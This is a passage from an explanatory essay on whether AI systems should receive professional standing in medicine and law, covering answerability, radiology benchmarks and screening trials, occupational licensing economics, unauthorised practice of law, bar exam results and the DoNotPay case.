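Some academics want to copy the whole system for supervising doctors and apply it to AI. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, matches controls on doctors with proposed equivalents for AI. A hospital decides which procedures a surgeon may perform there and can suspend her if her results are poor. A hospital committee would likewise decide which parts of its licensed scope an AI could use locally, and would switch the model off if it fell below set thresholds. As an equivalent to doctors' continuing education and periodic tests, the AI would retake updated benchmarks for every competence each year and report its clinical performance to a board.

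Full retesting every year is in one respect stricter than anything doctors face, since they don't have to keep resitting all their examinations. It is also quick, because a program can take a thousand tests overnight. Discipline is harder to copy, because although a company can retrain a model much as a board can order a doctor to retrain, correcting one fault in a model may create another. The board would probably have to treat the retrained model as a new applicant.

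In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman calls on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would use developer fees to certify autonomous systems against a performance standard. Bressman argues in the same piece that a patchwork of state rules will serve patients, providers and developers badly.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, comes closest to treating software as a practitioner. It would amend federal drug law so that an AI system could count as a "practitioner" who may prescribe, provided the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system and state law permitted it. The bill contains no disciplinary procedure, insurance requirement or duty to explain a prescription, so it lacks the provisions that would justify this permission for anyone who thinks answerability is essential. A state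 could add them, as Utah has added safeguards to its trials of AI prescribing, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

### Authors and inventors

Scientific journals quickly settled a similar question, whether a language model can be an author. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks several papers and preprints had listed it as an author. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept this, because authorship carries accountability for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, took the same position that May. Its definition of authorship already required every author to agree to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work, which a chatbot can't do.

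Under the journals' rules, a model could do most of the work on a paper and still not qualify as an author, because it can't answer for mistakes. The journals didn't argue that the models wrote badly or contributed little, so this is an unusually clear example of the answerability argument. The rule also deprives readers of very little, since a journal can publish the model's work under the names of people who vouch for it, whereas a hospital that insists on a responsible doctor may have to treat fewer patients.

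Patent offices have also refused machines, but mostly for other reasons. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The US, British and European offices all turned him down. A US appeals court upheld the refusal in 2022 because the patent statute calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2023. (South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its office doesn't examine whether applications deserve one.)

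These patent rulings were mainly about the wording of statutes and who owns an invention. The right to a patent starts with the inventor, and a machine can't own or transfer a right. US inventors must sign a declaration and can face penalties for a false one, so they are answerable to some extent. But an inventor whose device fails to work hasn't wronged anyone merely by inventing it. The cases show that the law often requires a human, but they only slightly support the idea that the reason is always responsibility for mistakes.

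### Whether the one who answers must be the one who decides

One objection is that companies are already answerable for mistakes. US hospitals hold state licences and pay damages when their employees are negligent, even though the hospital itself does not examine patients or choose drugs. A company that runs a medical AI could do the same. It might be a better defendant than a doctor, since it has more money and can correct a fault in every copy of its software at once.

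The AMA accepts part of this. Under its existing policy, reprinted with Tyroch's resolution, developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the AI's failures, and must accept that liability and carry insurance to match. Its October brief on liability divides the rest between hospitals and doctors. So even the organisation most firmly opposed to licensing AI as a physician thinks that someone other than the decision-maker can properly answer for an autonomous decision.

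Company licences usually supplement personal ones, however. An airline needs a certificate to operate, and so does each of its pilots, so after a crash the authorities can act against either. The same is largely true of hospitals and doctors. Many US states also forbid companies to practise medicine or control doctors' clinical decisions, and at the same June meeting the AMA's delegates voted to support a similar federal law. Cicero's licence would depart from this practice because the company would hold the only licence involved in the decision.

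Medicine already uses some machines that act without anyone being answerable in the way a doctor is. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without human approval. Nobody can discipline the device, and suing its maker is difficult because the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Patients accept defibrillators because they save lives, which suggests that answerability isn't strictly necessary for a machine to make life-and-death decisions. But a defibrillator's task is very narrow, and a cardiologist chose to implant it, so the example may not extend to a system that diagnoses any patient who comes in.

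Nonalgorithmic offers the best reply to the point about companies. A board can examine a physician, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. Under Cicero's act, the board can fine the company or revoke its licence, but software made the decision, and the act protects the only doctor involved. A fine may pay for an injury, but it doesn't explain why a patient who died was given the wrong drug.

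This is right about fines, but the explanation may not have to come from whoever made the decision. In a survey published in 1994, Charles Vincent and colleagues questioned 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action against British doctors and hospitals. Respondents wanted compensation, but they also wanted to know how the injury had happened, to prevent it happening to others, and to see the staff or the organisation account for what they had done. A company could meet much of this if the law forced it to open its records and testify.

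Investigators can run a program again on the same case, change the patient's age or one test result, and see whether the answer changes. They can't rerun a doctor's original decision this way. A doctor's account of her own reasoning may also be sincere but wrong, because people often misjudge what influenced them. The reliability of programs' explanations varies too. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, whereas a modern language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

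A software company can explain an error, but it can't easily take personal responsibility for it as a doctor can. When a doctor admits a mistake to a patient's family, she accepts that it was hers, and a disciplinary panel may be more lenient if she understands what she did. A company spokesperson can apologise, but didn't make the decision. How much this should count probably depends on how much additional harm patients would suffer to preserve it. Suppose a certain kind of error harms 4 in every 1,000 patients treated by doctors and would harm 2 in every 1,000 treated by a program. Insisting on a doctor who can answer in person would then mean 2,000 more injuries per million patients. Most people would probably give up the personal apology to avoid those injuries.

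Someone who values answerability because it prevents harm should then accept the program, as long as an independent body keeps checking that its error rate stays low. The checking is essential because a faulty update could cause the same mistake in every hospital on the same day. Revoking the program's licence would also be much harder than striking off one doctor, since thousands of patients might lose their care at once. A board might therefore hesitate to revoke it, and the company, knowing this, might be less deterred by the threat.

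A state could also require a named person at the company to answer for the system and have the power to switch it off. Cicero's act already provides for a medical director, and a legislature could remove the protection from automatic liability. But a doctor who answers for a million decisions she never saw could explain very few of them and might reasonably refuse the job.

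## Radiology and the view that a high test score is not the whole job

Someone who thinks a company could take responsibility for a program's mistakes may still doubt that the program does enough of a doctor's job to deserve any standing. John Whyte of the AMA made this argument when he questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. Radiology is the best field for examining this argument because reading scans was one of the first medical tasks at which programs matched specialists, yet hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find.

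In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter describes a patient who has an abdominal CT scan after unexplained weight loss. Hundreds of diseases could be responsible, and the radiologist has to look for all of them at once. She may also need to compare the scan with an ultrasound from four months earlier and an MRI from two years earlier. The same image can mean different things in different patients. In the early 1980s, Wachter's chest radiologist would call a faintly smudged X-ray normal in a straight man of 50, but a sign of a deadly AIDS-related pneumonia in a gay man of 26.

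Most programs that hospitals could buy in 2025 did much less than this. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that a typical one looked for a single finding in a single type of image, and that about 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US imaging. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a program correctly found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other. The company's representative explained that nobody had trained it on that bone.

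### What an examination score is evidence of

A human radiologist who could spot the first fracture would almost certainly have spotted the second. Examiners rely on this link between related skills because they can test only a small sample of what a doctor will have to do. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many kinds of mental test.

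There is some evidence that doctors who score higher on medical examinations have better patient outcomes. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) compared foreign-trained doctors' scores on a US licensing examination with the death rates of their heart patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 4% lower mortality. The examination was written, so it didn't directly test how well doctors looked after patients on a ward.

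The reasoning can be put in a formula. Let r be the correlation, within some group, between a tested skill and an untested one. If a member of the group scores z standard deviations above average on the test, the best simple estimate of the untested skill is

r × z

standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, a doctor who scores two standard deviations above average on the test is probably about one above average on the untested skill. But r describes a particular group. A correlation among medical graduates, who have all spent years on the same wards and lectures, gives no reason to expect the same correlation in a program that has only ever seen chest X-rays.

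Test scores are imperfect evidence about people as well. Works in Progress cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, which found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy on real patients. A study this small could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about what examinations show.

General-purpose language models are a harder case for this argument than single-purpose programs. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared about 100 language models on standard benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in their scores. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore usually does well on the others, much as people do. But none of the benchmarks measured how a model would perform over months in a hospital, so the scores may not predict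 it.

### Hinton's prediction and CheXNet

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists now". He was sure that programs built on such networks would outperform radiologists by about 2021. Better performance would justify ending their training only if reading images were most of a radiologist's job.

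The performance half of the prediction soon looked good. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford released CheXNet, a neural network that they had trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They tested its ability to detect pneumonia on 420 images against four radiologists, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged images that show pneumonia, and R is the share of pneumonia images that the reader flags. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

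Everyone scored low, largely because there was no independent proof of who had pneumonia. The researchers judged each radiologist against the other three, and the radiologists often disagreed. CheXNet did better than the radiologists, but they had to work from a single frontal image with no medical history. Radiologists rarely work that way, and it removed most of the context Wachter describes.

Later work showed how a high score can depend on the test. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia and found that they performed worse at hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. A human radiologist who moves to a new hospital may also need time to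 adjust, but she wouldn't have been diagnosing pneumonia from signs of which hospital took the X-ray.

Hinton's prediction about jobs was wrong, at least on his timescale. Wachter writes that medical students avoided radiology for a while because it seemed too risky, then returned as salaries stayed high and vacancies multiplied. If residency programmes had taken Hinton's advice, the United States would have had roughly a thousand fewer new radiologists every year since the early 2020s. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that Hinton has since revised his view.

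### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had some reason to be sceptical of test results, because they had seen a program fail in practice. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms for the radiologist to look at again. In early trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than those who worked alone. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying for it in 2001. Works in Progress reports that the government paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of US mammograms.

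A group of researchers then analysed about 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 ordinary clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that radiologists caught 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

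Neither study randomly assigned clinics or radiologists to use the software, so differences between those who used it and those who didn't may have affected the results. But an important benefit would probably have shown up in so many examinations. Part of the problem seems to have been that radiologists became less careful when the software marked nothing, and testing the software alone could not have revealed this.

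Regulators, insurers and hospitals were supposedly reluctant to trust machines, but they adopted this software quickly because of its test results and then took nearly two decades to stop paying for it. The episode supports the view that test scores mislead, but it also suggests that institutions don't always act on that view, particularly when a machine only advises and a doctor still signs the report.

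### Radiologists' jobs and how they spend their time

About 37,500 US radiologists treated Medicare patients in 2023. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that the number of radiologists should grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. Works in Progress reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, the second-highest pay of any medical specialty and 48% more than in 2015. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts that year, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

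Some reports of the shortage confuse radiologists with imaging technologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside Hinton's prediction. Technologists position patients and operate the scanners. A program that read every image perfectly would do none of their work and might increase demand for it.

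A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, is the usual evidence that reading images is less than half of the job. The radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, and teaching.

Suppose a program cuts the time a radiologist spends reading by some fraction c, and reading takes up a share p of her day. The share of her day that it saves is

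p × c

The table shows the hours saved in a ten-hour day, for p = 36% and for a radiologist who reads 70% of the time.

| Cut in reading time | Reads 36% of the day | Reads 70% of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 44% | 1.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 100% | 3.6 hours | 7.0 hours |

A program for one kind of scan saves much less. If mammograms take up a tenth of the first radiologist's reading time, cutting that time by 44% saves her less than ten minutes a day. Checking the program's output can take up the time saved. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to identify the false detections.

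The 36% figure is probably too low for the radiologists people talk about replacing. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that much of the remaining time went to teaching and interventional radiology (image-guided procedures such as opening a blocked artery). The total time also included meals. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of US radiologists did no interventional work in 2023. The 70% column may be more accurate for many of them.

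If a program took over all reading, which takes up 36% of radiologists' time, and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. So how radiologists spend their time can't by itself explain why hospitals are hiring. Growing demand is a better explanation. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read faster, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The population is also ageing, and older people have more scans.

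The job market is also a poor test of what AI could do, because radiologists have used it little. Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reported that about 30% of US radiologists routinely used AI in 2025, though other estimates are closer to half. Nearly all of the AI they used was assistive, so a radiologist still had to read the scan.

### Trials of AI in breast screening

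Tests of a program come closest to a radiologist's actual work in breast screening. The radiologist looks for one disease, in a standard set of images, in women who mostly have no symptoms. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so a program can do one of the readings without making the decision.

The best evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer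 readings in the AI group, and false positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to test, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

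Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (sensitivity), and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity). AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so patients may gain less than the detection figures suggest. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway.

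Germany's PRAIM study was larger but didn't randomise anyone. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites from 2021 to 2023, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Slightly fewer women were called back for more tests when AI was used. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they may have missed some differences in the cases for which radiologists chose to use the AI. The result matters mostly because it agrees with MASAI's and comes from routine care.

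In both studies a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the studies tested radiologists working with AI. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing AI alone. Two radiologists and a program read the same women's mammograms. The 2026 review reports that the program alone would have detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists together (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But if either radiologist or the program flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it before recalling the woman, so humans still made the final decision.

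The UK is trying AI as the second reader. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), a registry entry, describes the EDITH trial, planned for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. One group will have standard double reading. In the second group, AI will replace the second reader, and in the third it will sort mammograms into those read by one person and those read by two. The researchers would count one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile improvement, and will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000. They planned to enrol women from May 2026 to late 2028, so there are no results yet.

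Earlier British studies of Google's software, which O'Hare summarises for Imperial College London, show why such a trial is necessary. On old mammograms from about 116,000 women, whose later health the researchers already knew, the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 against 7.54 for the first human reader, and had fewer false positives. On 9,266 current cases in London, it flagged more women for recall than the human readers did, even after the researchers adjusted its threshold two weeks in. This was much less disappointing than computer-aided mammography, but moving from old images to current ones again changed the result.

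### The proposal from New York's hospital chief

On March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports that his proposal was narrower. He wanted AI to do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays, with radiologists checking the abnormal ones.

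David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, supported him with a figure from his own system. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from its AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because most women who attend screening don't have cancer. In MASAI's control group, a program that declared every mammogram clear would have been wrong about 68 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure is also hard to compare with trial results. More than 15 women per 10,000 in each MASAI group had an interval cancer, so he was probably counting errors differently or over a shorter period.

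Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The doctors' union at Katz's hospitals objected that AI should strengthen doctors' judgment, not replace it (Quee, 2026, *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*). Neither Suhail nor the union gave evidence about error rates.

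Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, argued more specifically that dismissing radiologists would save little money, in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Radiology labour is less than 1% of his system's $9.2 billion budget, so dismissing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. This is a fair reply to the promise of major savings, but it doesn't address whether the AI is good enough.

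Seth, a radiologist who works for the AI company Rad AI, argued that people who talk of "replacement" assume that radiologists only analyse images. In his view, radiologists also fit findings into the patient's history, weigh uncertainty and decide what matters, and current AI falls short at both detection and judgment. He is right about complicated scans, where most programs cover only a few of the possible findings. His argument is weaker against Katz's proposal for screening, because a hospital that lets a program clear normal mammograms would still have radiologists to teach residents and talk to surgeons.

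The view that a high score is not the whole job has a general weakness. It gives a good reason not to call a program a radiologist, but much less reason to refuse it the one task on which it has been tested, unless the untested work is closely tied to that task. The two are usually closely tied in an abdominal CT scan but often aren't in a routine mammogram, although the radiologist may know that the patient has found a lump, or notice that the image is too poor to read.

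### Language models and whole cases

The most serious objection to this view is that researchers have begun to test AI on much larger parts of a doctor's job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes tasks like spotting a tumour from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor turns untidy information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Several recent studies have compared general language models with doctors at open-ended reasoning.

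Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before committing to a diagnosis. A separate model held the full case file and revealed only what the system asked for. The best-known version of the system was right in about 80% of cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors, working on a subset of the cases, averaged 20% and spent more on tests.

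The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them consult colleagues, search the internet or use a language model. In practice, the doctors would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The cases were chosen for being puzzling, and all the patients were ill. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would therefore do well in this test, even though it would do badly in a family doctor's surgery.

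Tao Tu and colleagues at Google (2025) tested conversation as well as diagnosis. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and exchanged text messages with either a model called AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors also preferred it on nearly all of their measures, including some about empathy. But doctors seldom meet new patients by text message, so the format probably put them at a disadvantage.

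Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. Using the records available just after a nurse had assessed the patient, o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases. Two senior doctors working from the same records did so in about half. This is stronger evidence than a test on published puzzles, because the records were as messy as usual and nobody had selected the cases for being interesting.

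In a 2026 study, AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by text before their appointments at a US teaching hospital, while a doctor supervised. Reviewers who didn't know which diagnoses were AMIE's and which were the doctors' rated them similar in quality. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost less.

None of the models in these studies examined a patient, carried out a procedure or looked after anyone for weeks as the illness changed. In the Microsoft and Boston studies the models worked from text, so wherever a scan mattered, a human radiologist had usually already described what was on it. These results are therefore a more direct threat to the standing of doctors who diagnose from records than to that of radiologists.

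General models were at first much worse than radiologists at reading difficult scans. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published a set of 50 hard cases on which qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, more than the trainees. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

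Someone who holds that the test is not the whole job can reply to each new study by pointing to what it left out. This reply has been correct so far, but it is getting less persuasive. In 2017 the untested parts of the job included taking a history, choosing tests and combining the results, and researchers have since tested all three. To keep the argument refutable, its defenders would have to say which results would satisfy them. A reasonable choice would be a randomised trial in which a model managed ordinary patients from first complaint to recovery, doctors stepped in only for emergencies, and researchers counted deaths, missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

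### Rules that ask only for a physician

Some rules deny programs standing for reasons unrelated to the breadth of the job. The US regulation on mammography, eCFR's *Quality standards*, requires a licensed physician to interpret each mammogram and requires the report to include that physician's name. The physician must have 60 hours of education in mammography and either a specialty certificate or at least three months of training in reading mammograms. After that, she must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, or about nine a week.

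Apart from the licence, nearly all these conditions are about reading mammograms. A physician could meet them while working alone from home, without ever teaching a resident or meeting a patient, and her standing would be no lower. If institutions withheld standing from anyone who did only a small part of the job, they would have to withhold it from her too.

The UK lets specially trained radiographers, who are not doctors, read screening mammograms. They are allowed to do this one narrow task because they have shown they can do it. Someone who holds that a high test score is not the whole job could answer that a radiographer's training, unlike a program's score, is evidence of other abilities, such as noticing when something is odd and asking for help. This is a good answer for CheXNet, but it is less convincing for a program that has read hundreds of thousands of mammograms in trials, where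 researchers could count how often it missed something odd.

The American rule may also simply be outdated. Its main requirements took effect in 1999, when no program could read a mammogram well enough for anyone to consider letting it work alone. Katz spoke of changing New York's regulations, but for mammograms this federal rule would also be an obstacle.

*H.R. 8526* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill David Schweikert introduced in April, would remove the obstacle by changing a few words. It would let "a machine-learning or artificial intelligence system" interpret mammograms in place of a physician, and would delete the requirement for the physician's signature. The bill sets no accuracy standard for the system. Someone who thinks test scores mislead would want a standard based on results from working clinics, but would have no obvious reason to insist that a doctor read the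 mammograms.

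## Law and the view that professions are protecting their territory

A rule that only physicians may read mammograms, however well a program reads them, might protect patients or physicians. Professionals usually write the rules about who may do their work, or advise the legislators who write them, and they can charge more when they have fewer competitors. On the view that professions are protecting their territory, they deny standing to machines mainly to preserve their members' incomes and control. They can ignore a weak program because it doesn't threaten their fees, but they have reason to resist one that performs well enough to compete with them. Better performance should then make refusal more likely, whereas it should make refusal less likely if institutions reward a good track record.

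Law is a good test of this view because American lawyers control their market more than most professions do. In most states the supreme court, whose judges are lawyers, decides who may practise law and disciplines lawyers.

### How professions divide up work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that the history of any profession is largely a history of its competition with others. Each tries to establish a "jurisdiction", meaning recognised control over some kind of work. This control is exclusive, so a profession that gains it usually takes it from another. Abstract knowledge helps a profession compete by letting it redescribe problems as its own. For example, a quarrel between neighbours over a fence becomes a question of property law, and so a job for a lawyer.

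Abbott describes several ways these contests can end. One profession may win the work outright or share it with another. It may also keep control of the work while subordinates do much of it, as nurses have long done for doctors. Subordination appeals to a profession when a newcomer is too useful to exclude. This suggests that lawyers would welcome AI programs that work for lawyers and resist those that work directly for clients, even when the software is the same.

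*The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), by the sociologist Paul Starr, describes how American doctors gained control of medicine. In the 1830s and 1840s many states repealed their medical licensing laws, which a lot of voters saw as an elite privilege. States began restoring licensing in the 1870s, and doctors' organisations then pressed for stricter standards. The number of medical schools fell from 162 in 1906 to 95 in 1915. Closing bad schools protected patients, but having fewer new doctors also raised the incomes of existing ones, so this history is consistent with doctors protecting either the public or their own territory.

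But Starr thought lobbying was only part of how doctors gained power. The early licensing laws were too weak to exclude many people, and patients had come to depend on doctors' judgment as medicine became more scientific and harder for outsiders to follow. If he was right, a profession may find it hard to keep machines out by law alone once the public prefers them.

### What a licence adds to pay

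In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than unlicensed workers with similar education and experience. This figure may overstate the effect of licensing, because licensed workers may be more capable in ways a survey doesn't record. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) partly avoided this problem by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't. They found that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment in the occupation by about 29%.

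Every state licenses lawyers, so researchers can't compare states that license them with states that don't. Mario Pagliero (2011) instead used differences between states' bar examinations. He estimated that licensing raised new lawyers' salaries by more than $20,000 a year, and concluded that the difficulty of the examinations was more consistent with a profession maximising its pay than with one maximising public benefit. Both conclusions depend heavily on his model of the market.

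Higher pay doesn't show that a licence is bad for clients, who may be getting better service for the money. Rules on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training and can do much of a family doctor's work, provide a more direct test. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states that restricted these nurses' power to prescribe with states that did not. Doctors earned more in the restrictive states, nurse practitioners earned less, and a child's routine check-up cost between 3% and 16% more. The researchers found no difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. These are fairly crude measures of quality, but a defender of the restriction would need to answer this kind of evidence. The AMA's opposition to licensing AI as a physician also raises the question of whether the restriction improves care or only protects doctors' incomes.

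### The ban on unauthorised practice of law

US states forbid people without a law licence to practise law, although anyone may represent themselves. In a complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) noted that the Illinois Supreme Court has defined legal practice to include preparing legal documents of all kinds and, "in general, all advice to clients" connected with the law. Doing the work correctly is no defence, so someone without a licence who charges a neighbour $50 to draft a sound will has still broken the rule.

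Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, finds two motives in the history of the ban on unlicensed legal practice: protecting the public and protecting lawyers from competition. For much of the early nineteenth century, many states let almost anyone practise law. In 1842 New Hampshire gave that right to every citizen over 21. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, saying that litigants needed protection from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to do legal work without lawyers and were much more powerful competitors than the occasional amateur. Illinois banned them from providing legal services in 1917.

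The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, set up a committee on unauthorised practice in 1930, early in the Depression. Bar associations later negotiated agreements with bankers, accountants and estate agents about who would do which work. These agreements closely resemble the settlements Abbott describes. Many bar associations also published minimum fees until 1975, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the practice in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*. A couple buying a house had brought the case after they couldn't find a lawyer who would check the title for less than the minimum fee.

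If the ban exists to protect clients, one would expect complaints to come from injured clients. Deborah Rhode, a law professor at Stanford, surveyed the bodies that enforced it for *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981). Only about 2% of their inquiries, complaints and investigations came from customers and involved a specific injury. That figure probably understates the harm, because people who get bad legal advice often don't discover it. In a similar case, North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth after dentists complained. According to the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision in the case, most of those complaints were about low prices and few mentioned harm.

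### Bar examinations

Applicants for a law licence normally have to pass a bar examination. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use. That was above the pass mark in all of them. OpenAI described a nearly identical score as around the top 10% of candidates.

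Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 10% figure relied on candidates who sat the examination in February. Many of them had already failed it in July. He compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
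| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The essays resemble legal work more than the multiple-choice questions do, and GPT-4 was much weaker at them. Katz and his colleagues marked the essays themselves, without the training that official markers get. Even so, a person who scored only average among those who passed would have met the examination requirement. OpenAI publicized the percentile, but admission requires a passing score, whatever the percentile, along with good character and usually a law degree.

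Passing the bar examination is no longer remarkable for a leading model. In a comparison on about 200 legal research questions, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while practising lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Models released since then are stronger. But tools that are accurate on average can still make alarming errors. In a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), specialist legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests took place in 2024, so current tools may do better.

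### DoNotPay and the lawsuits against AI companies

DoNotPay, an American company that began by helping people contest parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have AI tell a defendant through an earpiece what to say in traffic court. He dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

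The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, finalised an order against DoNotPay in February 2025. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. It may not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim. The order protects clients for reasons unrelated to lawyers' fees. A company with good test results could satisfy it without employing a lawyer.

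An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, had also sued DoNotPay over its lack of a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm hadn't shown that it had lost any business. The suit fits the territorial view well, since the plaintiff was a competitor complaining about a service it had never used, but the dismissal shows that a firm's wish to protect its fees isn't always enough to sustain a lawsuit.

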